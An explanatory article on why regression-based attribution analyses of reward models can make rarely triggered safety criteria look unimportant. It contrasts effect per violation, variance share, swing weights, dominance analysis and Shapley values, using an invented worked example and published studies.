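# Why attribution analyses of reward models can understate rarely triggered safety criteria

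## Reward models, safety criteria and what an attribution analysis reports

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns one number, meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chatbot produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Features that raise the score tend to become more common in the chatbot's responses, so developers and outside researchers want to know what the score depends on.

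An attribution analysis is any method that divides a reward model's scores, or the human choices behind them, among named criteria such as helpfulness, formatting and avoidance of harm, and ranks the criteria by how much each explains. A safety criterion can easily rank near the bottom. Sometimes this is because safety hardly affects the score, but a sample may also contain so few unsafe responses that safety would rank low even if the reward model penalised every one of them severely.

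### How a reward model learns from pairs

The training data consist mostly of comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers usually take a language model, attach a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, and train the combined model until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

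The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as the exponential of a score $r$, this becomes

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people made, averaged over all pairs. This quantity is 0.05 for a pair in which the chosen response leads by 3 points and 3.05 for one in which it trails by 3 points, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

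The formula contains only the difference between the scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt therefore doesn't change any comparison between responses to that prompt. A score of 4 on a cooking question and 2 on a legal question doesn't necessarily mean that the cooking answer is better. An attribution analysis of a model trained this way is more reliable when it uses score differences between two responses to the same prompt.

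### From ratings to a ranking

The analyst begins with a sample of response pairs and a list of criteria. Human raters, or commonly a language model, then rate every response on every criterion. For example, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Llama3-70B-Instruct to rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, one of which is that a response should not stereotype people by race, gender or sexual orientation. The analyst subtracts one response's ratings from the other's in each pair, fits a regression of the reward difference on the rating differences, and ranks the criteria by some measure taken from the fit.

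A regression finds the weighted sum of rating differences that comes closest to the observed outcome. Each weight, called a regression coefficient, is how much the outcome changes when one rating difference grows by one unit and the others stay fixed. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of texts that Anthropic collected to make chatbots helpful and harmless. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each text on 19 criteria, then regressed an open-source reward model's scores on the labels, with an adjustment for each prompt. The coefficient for harmlessness was 2.09, so a harmless text scored 2.09 points above a harmful one, all else equal. Scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2.

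A coefficient measures how strongly the outcome responds to a criterion, but not how much of the outcome's variation the criterion accounts for. Measuring that requires variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) R² is the fraction of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. It is 0 if the ratings don't help predict the reward and 1 if they predict it perfectly.

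R² depends on the sample as well as the criterion. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that the same harmfulness score explained 65% of the variance in reward in a training environment where the model answers questions about its own beliefs, and 5% in an environment called Therapy Talk. Neither figure makes sense as "the importance of harmfulness" unless the environment is named.

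Some analysts rank criteria by their coefficients, and others rescale every variable to a standard deviation of 1 before doing so. Others divide R² among the criteria with dominance analysis or Shapley values, which are designed for criteria that overlap. A criterion's variance share is the part of the variation that such a method assigns to it.

### Scores and choices are different things

Published analyses use both the reward model's score and the human choice as regression outcomes. A score is continuous, so ordinary regression and R² apply, whereas a yes-or-no choice calls for logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes, and a counterpart to R² called pseudo-R². More importantly, a regression on choices describes the people who made them, while a regression on scores describes what the reward model learned from those choices, along with anything it retained from earlier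 training.

Human choices and reward model scores can differ widely. In the analysis by Revel and colleagues, the reward model scored the human-rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, even though the dataset was part of its training data. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference labels are not ground truth, because people make them under instructions and time pressure, two reasonable annotators may disagree, and a labeler may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Whatever the cause, a low rank for safety in the human choices does not establish a low rank in the model's scores, or the reverse.

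The outcome variable can also be the choices of AI judges, since developers often use language models in place of human annotators. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, ran the same regression on human choices and on the choices of three AI judges over 27,734 pairs. One criterion was whether a response fulfils an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing. The estimated effect of fulfilling such a request on the chance of winning was about six percentage points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for humans. The humans and AI judges compared the same pairs, so the gap comes entirely from differences in their judgments.

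What people say they value can also differ from what they reward in their ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants first stated how much various qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Safety averaged 80.5 out of 100 in stated importance, behind helpfulness, factuality and fluency. In the ratings, however, length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, mattered at least as much as text-based measures of the qualities it had asked about. This does not show that participants were insincere, because those who prioritised a quality did favour responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it. Part of the mismatch therefore comes from how the analyst measures the quality.

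### A worked example

An invented dataset makes the problem easier to see, because the right answer is known in advance. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 pairs of responses, and the reward difference between response A and response B in each pair follows this equation exactly:

reward difference = 1.0 × helpfulness difference + 0.5 × formatting difference − 3 × violation difference + noise

Every difference is A's value minus B's. The helpfulness and formatting differences each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at 0.5 because helpful responses also tend to be well laid out. A response commits a violation if it fails the safety criterion. The violation difference is +1 if only A commits a violation, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. It is +1 in 0.5% of pairs and −1 in another 0.5%, and it is unrelated to the other terms. Noise is everything in the reward that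 the three criteria don't capture.

| Term | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Formatting | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Overlap of helpfulness and formatting | – | – | 0.50 |
| Violation | −3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Noise | – | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Total | – | 1.58 | 2.50 |

Each contribution is the squared coefficient times the variance of the difference. For violations, this is 9 × 0.01, or 0.09. The overlap arises because helpfulness and formatting tend to push the reward in the same direction, and it equals 2 × 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5.

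The safety criterion's effect per violation is 3 points, so one violation lowers a response's score as much as a drop of three standard deviations in helpfulness. If two responses are otherwise equal, the one with the violation has a 4.7% chance of being chosen under the Bradley–Terry formula. The differing share d, the fraction of pairs in which exactly one response contains the violation, is 0.01. The three criteria together explain 1.84 of the total variance of 2.50, an R² of about 74%, and violations account for 3.6% of the total. An analyst who saw only the 3.6% figure would probably report, wrongly, that the reward model is almost insensitive to safety.

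### Four readings of a low safety score

A low score for a safety criterion can mean that violations have no effect on the reward, that they hardly varied in the sample, that the estimate was too imprecise to be useful, or that the analysis attributed their effect to a correlated criterion.

There may simply be no effect. Reward models and human raters can even favour the unsafe response. Revel and colleagues also scored HH-RLHF with an earlier version of their reward model, which had not yet been trained on that dataset. Its harmlessness coefficient was −0.85, meaning that it scored harmless text lower. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that on LMArena, where users compare chatbots' answers and vote, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning response was often toxic. A variance share has no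 sign, so a ranking based on variance shares cannot distinguish a penalty for harm from an equally large bonus for it.

A criterion can also score low because the responses in each pair rarely differ on it. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from the preferences that its annotators express. If both responses in every pair take a secular stance, or both take a traditional one, the choices contain no information about which stance people prefer, however strongly they feel. The same is true of harmlessness when both responses are harmless. In the invented dataset, 9,900 of the 10,000 pairs provide no information about the size of the penalty for a violation.

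Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) encountered this problem with human raters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs for ten types of error, including harmfulness, and another group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. A lasso regression gave weight to six types of error, with refusal weighted most heavily. The other four were also the rarest, each present in under 1% of outputs, and the researchers say they would still expect harmfulness to influence quality scores in general. The lasso made zero weights more likely because it sets small contributions to exactly zero. With the penalty they used, under the scaling common in statistical software, an error present in 1% of outputs and unrelated to the other errors would have to lower the quality score by about a full point before it received any weight.

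Even where a criterion varies a little, its estimate may be too imprecise to rank. The invented dataset has enough informative pairs, 100, for a reliable estimate. The standard error of the violation coefficient, which is the estimate's typical distance from the true value across repeated samples, is about 0.08. If only two of 200 pairs were informative, the standard error would be about 0.57, and an estimate anywhere between −1.9 and −4.1 would be unsurprising. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports this problem in a study of how 84 properties of responses, including refusals and disclaimers, relate to how well reward models predicted human choices. In one of the study's two datasets, a single model had written all the responses to each prompt, and differences between responses were so rare that the researchers had trouble getting reliable importance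 estimates.

Correlated criteria are another problem, because a regression can separate two of them only through the pairs in which they differ from each other. If the analyst in the worked example had not rated helpfulness, the formatting coefficient would be 1.0 instead of 0.5, because it would include part of the reward for helpfulness. The violation coefficient would be unaffected only because the example makes violations independent of the other criteria. Real ratings are seldom so independent. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some responses that belonged to a different prompt, the crowdworkers marked them down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, though a mismatched prompt does not make a statement false. If raters marked harmful responses down for helpfulness in the same way, the ratings would count part of the safety penalty as lower helpfulness before any regression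 was run.

An analyst can test for this by adding the suspected confounder to the regression or by removing the pairs in which it appears. Movva and colleagues did both for LMArena users' apparent dislike of responses that avoid sexual content, which might actually have been a dislike of refusals. The effect remained after they controlled for refusals, and it did not change when they dropped the 8.8% of the data in which either response explicitly refused.

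## Deciding what "important" is to mean

King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, imagines a researcher who wants to know whether apples or oranges do more to reduce visits to the doctor. In the researcher's regression, each extra apple per week goes with 1.5 fewer visits a year, and each extra orange with 0.25 fewer. For someone who can eat only one more piece of fruit, the apple is the better choice. But if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange costs 5, a dollar buys either two apples, for 3 fewer visits, or 20 oranges, for 5 fewer. The ranking reverses because the researcher has asked a different question of the same regression.

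Someone who asks how important safety is to a reward model may want to know how far the score falls when a response violates a safety criterion, how much of the variation in scores comes from violations, how much people say they care about safety, or how a chatbot would behave after training on the scores. A rarely triggered safety criterion can rank first by one of these measures and last by another.

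### Theoretical, level and dispersion importance

*Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) summarises three meanings of importance that the political scientist Christopher Achen distinguished in a 1982 book on regression. Let $b$ be the regression coefficient of a predictor $X$, and $s_X$ and $s_Y$ the standard deviations of the predictor and the outcome.

Theoretical importance is $b$ itself. Achen considered it the right measure when the predictor has a natural scale. Violations have one, because a response either commits a violation or doesn't. $b$ is then the effect per violation, which is a loss of 3 points in the worked example. It is the figure to use for judging whether a reward model penalises violations, and how heavily.

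Level importance is $b$ times the mean of $X$, which is how much the predictor contributes to the average outcome. For a reward model, it has to be calculated from single responses, because the average difference between response A and response B is zero if their order is random. About 0.5% of the responses in the worked example commit a violation, so the level importance is −3 × 0.005, or −0.015, and removing every violation would raise the average score by only 0.015 points. A developer could use this figure to estimate how much reward a chatbot currently loses through violations. Level importance makes less sense for helpfulness, because the mean of a helpfulness rating depends on where the rating scale starts.

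Dispersion importance concerns the spread of the outcome. Achen measured it with the standardised coefficient, $b \times s_X / s_Y$, which is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. Achen also doubted that this was usually worth knowing, and criticised how routinely researchers reported it. Many other statisticians measure dispersion importance by dividing up the variance instead. When the predictors are uncorrelated the division is simple, as Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, shows: each predictor contributes $b^2 s_X^2$. Dividing this by the outcome's variance gives the variance share, which is the square of the standardised coefficient. (Correlated predictors need the more elaborate methods of the next section.)

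| Measure | Formula | Violation | Helpfulness | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect per unit | $b$ | −3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Standardised coefficient | $b\,s_X/s_Y$ | −0.19 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Variance share, leaving out overlap | $b^2 s_X^2/s_Y^2$ | 3.6% | 40% | 10% |

Violations rank first in the top row and last in the other two. The only new quantity in the lower rows is $s_X$, which is 0.1 for violations because the two responses differ in just 1% of pairs.

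King objects to the standardised coefficient for this reason. In King's example, three observations with $X$ values of 2, 4 and 4 and $Y$ values of 5, 5 and 6 give a coefficient of 0.25 and a standardised coefficient of 0.50. King then adds a fourth observation on the same regression line, with $X$ at 20 and $Y$ at 9.5. The relationship between $X$ and $Y$ is unchanged, so the coefficient stays at 0.25, but the standardised coefficient rises to 0.98 because the spread of $X$ has grown.

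The problem is worse for yes-or-no predictors, which King advises against standardising at all. The variance of such a predictor depends on how common "yes" is, so its standardised coefficient mixes the effect with the frequency. For the violation difference in the worked example, the variance is the differing share $d$, and the variance share is $b^2 d / s_Y^2$. If the analyst had drawn the pairs from prompts that invite harmful answers, and $d$ had been 25% instead of 1%, the variance share for the same reward model would have been 48% instead of 3.6%.

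### Why a weight needs a range

Decision analysis, the study of choosing between options that differ on several criteria, has a rule that applies here. A criterion's weight has no meaning until we specify how much the criterion can vary. A job-seeker may sincerely say that salary matters more than commuting time. But if two offers differ by $200 a year in salary and 90 minutes a day in commuting, the job-seeker should probably choose the one with the shorter commute.

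Decision analysts deal with this by using swing weights. They ask a person to imagine an option that is as bad as possible on every criterion, and to say which single criterion they would most like to move from its worst level to its best. That swing gets a score of 100, and the person scores the other swings relative to it. Each weight is a swing's score divided by the total. When the overall value is a weighted sum, as in the worked example, the weight is proportional to the size of the coefficient times the range:

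$$w_i = \frac{|b_i| \times (\text{best}_i - \text{worst}_i)}{\sum_j |b_j| \times (\text{best}_j - \text{worst}_j)}$$

Suppose the responses under consideration span 4 points on helpfulness and 4 points on formatting, and at least one commits a violation. The swings are then worth 4 points for helpfulness, 2 for formatting and 3 for the violation, so the safety criterion has a weight of 33%, compared with its variance share of 3.6%. The variance share is much lower because it depends on how often violations occur, while the swing weight depends only on whether they can occur. If no response commits a violation, the safety criterion's weight falls to zero.

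The choice of endpoints matters especially for safety. A scale that runs from "harmless" to "mildly rude" has a much smaller swing than one that runs from "harmless" to "gives working instructions for a weapon", even if both are labelled "safety".

### Stated importance and the PRISM figures

Stated importance is the average rating people give when asked how much a quality matters. It is useful for setting goals because a developer may want a reward model to respect priorities that everyday choices don't reveal. But surveys rarely specify the range of outcomes to consider. PRISM participants rated how important it was that a model "produces responses that are safe and do not risk harm", and each could picture a different kind of harm. Their average ratings of 80.5 for safety and 89.6 for helpfulness don't show how much helpfulness they would give up to avoid a violation. Their ratings also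 varied more for safety than for almost any other quality on the list, with a standard deviation of 25.1 points, compared with 14.3 for helpfulness.

PRISM also asked about safety after each conversation. Participants took the response they had rated highest, scored how well it did on each quality, and then scored how much that quality was a reason for choosing it. Chen and colleagues report the average scores.

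| Quality | Stated importance | Performance of chosen response | Reason for choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 84.4 | 82.6 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 85.1 | 72.1 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | 68.8 | 66.0 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 63.7 | 62.1 |
| Fit with own values | 54.2 | 74.2 | 67.0 |

Range restriction would be a natural explanation for the safety row. If nearly all the responses were safe, people could care about safety, see that their chosen response was safe, and still have little reason to mention it when explaining the choice.

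The other rows support this only in part. Safety scored 8.4 points lower as a reason for choice than in stated importance, which is not unusual, since factuality dropped by 9.3 and diversity by 10.0. Safety stands out more in the gap between performance and reason. Chosen responses scored higher on safety than on any other quality, but safety scored 13 points lower as a reason for choosing them. The next largest gap was 7.2 points, for fit with one's own values, and the rest were under 3. A quality that most of the available responses shared would produce such a gap.

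However, participants scored the performance of only the chosen response, and range restriction depends on how much the responses differed. The average of 85.1 for chosen responses does not show how safe the rejected ones were. If those were much less safe, safety varied a great deal and may have decided many choices. Alternatively, people may treat safety as a minimum standard, discarding an unsafe response at once and then explaining their choice by whatever separated the acceptable ones. The averages for reasons also leave out participants who answered "not applicable", which they did for safety in 11% of unguided conversations and about 6% of the others.

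Chen and colleagues measured safety by counting cautious phrases in each response, such as advice to see a professional. One standard deviation more of these phrases changed a rating by 0.05 points out of 100, with a standard error of 0.16, while one standard deviation more length added 5.56 points. The count had almost no relationship with how safe participants thought a response was, so its small effect doesn't show that they were indifferent to safety. Participants who prioritised safety did favour the models that others perceived as safer, so safety must have varied somewhat. The figures are still compatible with range restriction, but showing it would require safety ratings for the rejected responses too.

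### Effect and frequency in seven datasets

In October 2025, Movva and colleagues published an analysis that reports both effect and frequency. It covers seven datasets: LMArena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, votes on Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data for the open model Tulu 3. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

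The researchers derived the criteria from the response pairs rather than starting with a list. For each pair, they converted each response into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rewrite each difference as a combination of a few recurring features. It learned 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model read pairs in which a feature was strong and described that feature, for example as "refuses user's request". The researchers kept the descriptions that passed a statistical check on other pairs.

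These features are the dataset's measurable preferences, which the researchers could identify without knowing which response anyone chose. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions, but the two datasets had different measurable preferences. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses were similar in style but differed in content, such as whether they mentioned environmental issues.

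The researchers estimated expressed preferences with a separate logistic regression of people's choices on each feature, controlling for the difference in length. They report each result as a change in win rate, alongside the feature's prevalence (the share of pairs in which it is active). Since a feature is a difference between two responses, prevalence is close to the differing share $d$.

The win-rate change compares pairs in which response A has the feature with pairs in which response B has it. The researchers randomised the order of the responses, so a change of −31 points for refusals means a refusing response won roughly 34.5% of the time and the other response won 65.5%.

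| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change | Prevalence | Prevalence × change² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19% | 45% | 0.0162 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% | 0.0154 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14% | 9% | 0.0018 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% | 23% | 0.0045 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14% | 9% | 0.0018 |
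| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34% | 27% | 0.0312 |

The last column, which isn't from the study, is a rough index of variance share, the fraction of the variance in people's choices that a feature would explain on its own. On LMArena, refusals have a larger effect than Markdown formatting, but formatting scores slightly higher on the index because responses differ in formatting almost three times as often as they differ in refusal.

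That reversal is fragile, because the published figures are whole percentages and rounding alone could put refusals back ahead. The index also ignores overlap between features and counts a faint difference in formatting the same as a striking one. Other comparisons in the table are more secure. On LMArena, avoiding sexual roleplay has about three-quarters the effect of formatting, but its index is only about a ninth as large. In HH-RLHF, deflecting a question and engaging with a violent or illegal request have the same effect, −14 points, but deflecting scores two and a half times as high on the index only because it is more common.

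The method uses 32 features, with about four active per pair, so the average feature has to be active in around 12.5% of pairs. A violation that distinguishes the two responses in only 1% of pairs would seldom get its own feature, so its absence from the list is weak evidence that nobody cares about it. Coverage also varies by dataset. The features achieve 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over random guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, where most of what predicts people's choices is not on the list.

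The 2024 study by Revel and colleagues used HH-RLHF too, but ranked features by their coefficients alone. Harmlessness had one of the largest coefficients after training, at 2.09, compared with 0.81 for eloquence. Both features are yes-or-no labels, so their coefficients share a form. Eloquence would match harmlessness in variance only if pairs that differ in eloquence were about 6.7 times as common as pairs that differ in harmlessness, and even then the ranking by coefficients would be the same. Ranking by coefficients therefore keeps a safety criterion from being ranked low merely because it is rare. That was a risk here, since GPT-4 Turbo's labels showed no difference in either helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. However, coefficients don't show which features decide an ordinary comparison.

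### What happens to the trained model

For many purposes, the most relevant meaning of importance is the consequence for the chatbot that developers train on the scores. It can be written as a difference between two training runs:

$$\text{consequence} = \text{safety of the model trained with the change} - \text{safety of the model trained without it}$$

The change might be a new penalty, a deleted criterion or a set of corrected labels.

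Variance share is a poor guide to how much a criterion changes a chatbot's behaviour in training, as a simple calculation shows. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. In the ideal solution, the probability of each response is its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If a violation lowers the reward by 3 points, $\beta$ is 1 and all else is equal, training multiplies the odds of a violation by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. A chatbot that committed a violation in 1 response out of 200 would then do so in about 1 out of 4,000.

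A stylistic flaw that lowers the score by 0.6 points and separates 25% of pairs contributes 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09 to the variance, as much as the violation does. But training multiplies the flaw's odds by only $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55. Two criteria with the same variance share can therefore have very different consequences, because the change in the odds depends on the effect per violation, not on how often the criterion varied in the analyst's sample.

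Real training is more complicated than this, because the chatbot may find kinds of responses that the reward model has never scored, and a violation may bring a gain in apparent helpfulness that offsets the penalty. Direct experiments are therefore more informative. In one such experiment, Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model, built on Llama-3.2-3B, on LMArena choices and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random guessing would score 25%. It scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses.

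The researchers next found the pairs in which one response most clearly refused an unsafe request and the other complied. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in these pairs and retrained the reward model. With 1,000 labels flipped, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. The flipped labels were a small part of the LMArena data, which came from two releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering.

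The same 1,000 flips also changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the Elo scale, which rates competitors by their match results, and 16 of the 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points.

This is good evidence that a small set of safety-related pairs can strongly affect a reward model. But flipping a label both removes a preference for an unsafe response and adds a preference for a refusal, so the 37-point gain combines the two effects. The researchers could have estimated the harm done by the original labels alone by deleting those pairs instead. The experiment also tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show how much safer a chatbot trained on the corrected scores would be.

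### When variance share is the right measure

Variance share is a good measure of what drives the scores in a particular sample. It is useful to a developer who wants to know why some responses to ordinary users score higher than others. In the worked example, violations play no part in 99% of pairs, and helpfulness and formatting produce most of the differences, so an analysis that ranked violations first would mislead the developer. If formatting explained more than helpfulness, that would be a useful warning about what the reward model mostly responds to, even if no single formatting choice had a large effect.

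Variance share also has the practical advantage that it does not depend on the unit of measurement. Analysts often have some criteria on a ten-point scale and others as yes-or-no labels. Changing a rating from a ten-point to a hundred-point scale makes its coefficient ten times smaller but does not change its variance share. Grömping concludes that measures of this kind have no convincing theoretical basis, but that some are useful for a crude assessment when there is no good theory of the subject.

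King is more critical, arguing that the spread of points around a regression line is not intrinsically interesting and that R² describes only the sample it came from, with no counterpart in the wider population. This objection is serious if an analyst wants to draw conclusions about the reward model in general, but much weaker if the analyst is interested in the sample itself, such as a month of a chatbot's real conversations. The analyst must then limit the claim to those conversations. The index for harmful compliance is about 17 times higher in PKU-SafeRLHF than in HH-RLHF, and much of that gap comes from how often the responses in each dataset differed on it.

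None of the regression measures includes the harm a violation causes. If a reward model subtracted 3 points both for an insult and for usable instructions for making a poison, the two would have the same effect per violation and, if they were equally common, the same variance share. Someone has to judge separately how bad each outcome is, even when its variance share is low.

The effect per violation and the differing share are more useful reported separately than combined, whatever question the analysis is meant to answer. A reader who has both can calculate the contribution to the variance, but can't recover the effect per violation from that contribution alone.

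## Computing a ranking with dominance analysis and Shapley values

The variance shares in the previous section left out the overlap between helpfulness and formatting, which makes up a fifth of the variation in reward in the worked example (0.50 of 2.50). The two criteria produce this overlap together, so there is no obvious way to divide it between them. Dominance analysis divides it by adding each criterion to the regression at every possible stage, before and after the others, and averaging the increase in R².

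### The calculation

The analyst works through four steps:

1. Fit a regression of the reward difference on every possible subset of the criteria, and record each R².
2. For each criterion, calculate how much R² rises when it joins each subset that lacks it.
3. Average these increases separately for each subset size.
4. Average the results across sizes.

The three criteria of the worked example form seven subsets, and a regression with no criteria has an R² of 0.

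| Criteria in the regression | R² |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.625 |
| Formatting | 0.400 |
| Safety | 0.036 |
| Helpfulness and formatting | 0.700 |
| Helpfulness and safety | 0.661 |
| Formatting and safety | 0.436 |
| All three | 0.736 |

Adding helpfulness to formatting alone raises R² by 0.300 (0.700 − 0.400), and adding it to safety alone raises R² by 0.625 (0.661 − 0.036), an average of 0.4625. The same subtraction for every criterion and subset gives the following table.

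| Already in the regression | Helpfulness adds | Formatting adds | Safety adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.625 | 0.400 | 0.036 |
| One other criterion (average) | 0.4625 | 0.2375 | 0.036 |
| Both other criteria | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.036 |
| Average of the three rows | 0.4625 | 0.2375 | 0.036 |

The bottom row gives the ranking. Its entries add up to 0.736, the R² of the full regression, so helpfulness accounts for 63% of the variation that the criteria explain, formatting for 32% and safety for 5%. An analyst could also report safety's 0.036 as 3.6% of the total variation in reward. Published rankings use both kinds of percentage, so readers need to know which kind a given ranking uses.

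Safety violations are unrelated to the other criteria in this example, so they add 0.036 at every stage, the same variance share calculated earlier by hand. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show that each input's Shapley value equals its share of the variance in any weighted sum of independent inputs. Averaging over subsets therefore solves the problem of overlap, but safety still scores low because violations are rare.

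### Complete, conditional and general dominance

Budescu introduced the method in *Dominance Analysis* (1993), where one predictor dominates another if it is more useful in every subset regression. Azen and Budescu added two looser definitions in 2003. Luchman (2024), in *Relative importance analysis for count regression models*, sets out all three with formulas:

- **Complete dominance:** A adds more than B to every subset that contains neither of them.
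- **Conditional dominance:** A adds more than B on average at every subset size.
- **General dominance:** A adds more than B when the averages for all sizes are themselves averaged.

Complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance. In the worked example, helpfulness completely dominates formatting, and formatting completely dominates safety. Formatting adds 0.400 and safety adds 0.036 when each enters the regression alone. When helpfulness is already included, they add 0.075 and 0.036. Safety therefore ranks last by the strictest of these definitions, even though a violation subtracts three points and safety has the largest coefficient. Complete dominance shows that a ranking doesn't depend on the order in which criteria enter the regression, but the ranking can still depend on the choice of sample.

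The definitions of dominance can disagree. Suppose that a violation lowered the score by 5 points instead of 3, and that the noise were smaller, so that the total variance stayed at 2.50. Safety would then add 0.100 at every stage. Formatting would still have the higher overall average, 0.2375, and so would generally dominate safety. But once helpfulness was in the regression, formatting would add only 0.075, less than safety. Publishing only the overall averages would hide that, for anyone who already has the helpfulness ratings, safety ratings improve the prediction more than formatting ratings do. The full table of increases would show this and takes up little space.

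### Why the average is a Shapley value

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Members join one at a time, each is credited with the increase in earnings when they join, and these credits are averaged over all possible joining orders. If the members are criteria and the earnings are R², each criterion's average is its general dominance score. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) reports that statisticians have invented this division of R² several times under different names since 1980, and that the link to Shapley's work was pointed out only in 1992.

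For criterion $i$ among $p$ criteria, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\bar{\Delta}_i(k)$$

where $\bar{\Delta}_i(k)$ is the average rise in R² when $i$ joins a subset of $k$ other criteria. This is the four-step calculation above. It agrees with the average over orders because, in a random order, $i$ is equally likely to take any of the $p$ positions, and the criteria ahead of it are equally likely to be any subset of the right size. With three criteria, the empty subset gets a weight of 1/3, each subset of one gets 1/6, and the subset of two gets 1/3.

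Of the six orders in which the three criteria can enter, helpfulness comes before formatting in three, adding 0.625 each time, and after it in the other three, adding 0.300. The difference of 0.325 is the overlap, the part of R² that either criterion could supply, and each receives half of it. (This is larger than the fifth of the variance mentioned above because helpfulness ratings also predict some of the reward that comes from formatting itself, and vice versa.) The equal split is a convention, and the data provide no evidence that half of the overlap is really due to formatting.

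The number of regressions roughly doubles with each new criterion. Ten criteria need 1,023 regressions and 19 need 524,287, which are feasible numbers for ordinary regression. The 84 properties in the study by Verhoeven and colleagues would need about 2 × 10²⁵, so for long lists analysts estimate the average from a random sample of subsets or orders.

### When the outcome is a choice

If the outcome is which response a person chose, the analyst uses logistic regression and needs a replacement for R². Acemoglu and colleagues list the properties it should have. It should never fall when a criterion is added, it should be 0 for a model without criteria, and it should be 1 for a perfect fit. McFadden's pseudo-R² has all three for yes-or-no outcomes:

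$$R^2_{\text{McF}} = 1-\frac{\ell(\text{model})}{\ell(\text{no criteria})}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigned to the choices people made. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

Some software divides the log-likelihood itself, which gives the same ranking but makes the numbers hard to interpret. In a model of how many car-insurance claims people made, Acemoglu and colleagues found that the type of car contributed 2.92 to the log-likelihood, more than any other predictor. That number alone doesn't show how small the contribution was. All 13 predictors together explained only 3.4% of what a perfect model would.

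In the worked example, safety has a low pseudo-R² because violations are rare. Suppose people choose between responses as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. In the 100 pairs where exactly one response commits a violation, that response wins about 10% of the time. (The figure was 4.7% for otherwise equal responses, but here the response with the violation is sometimes much better in other ways.) Knowing which response commits the violation removes about 53% of the uncertainty in those pairs, measured by log-likelihood, and none in the other 9,900. The pseudo-R² for safety alone is therefore 0.53 × 0.01, or about 0.005, compared with about 0.15 for helpfulness alone.

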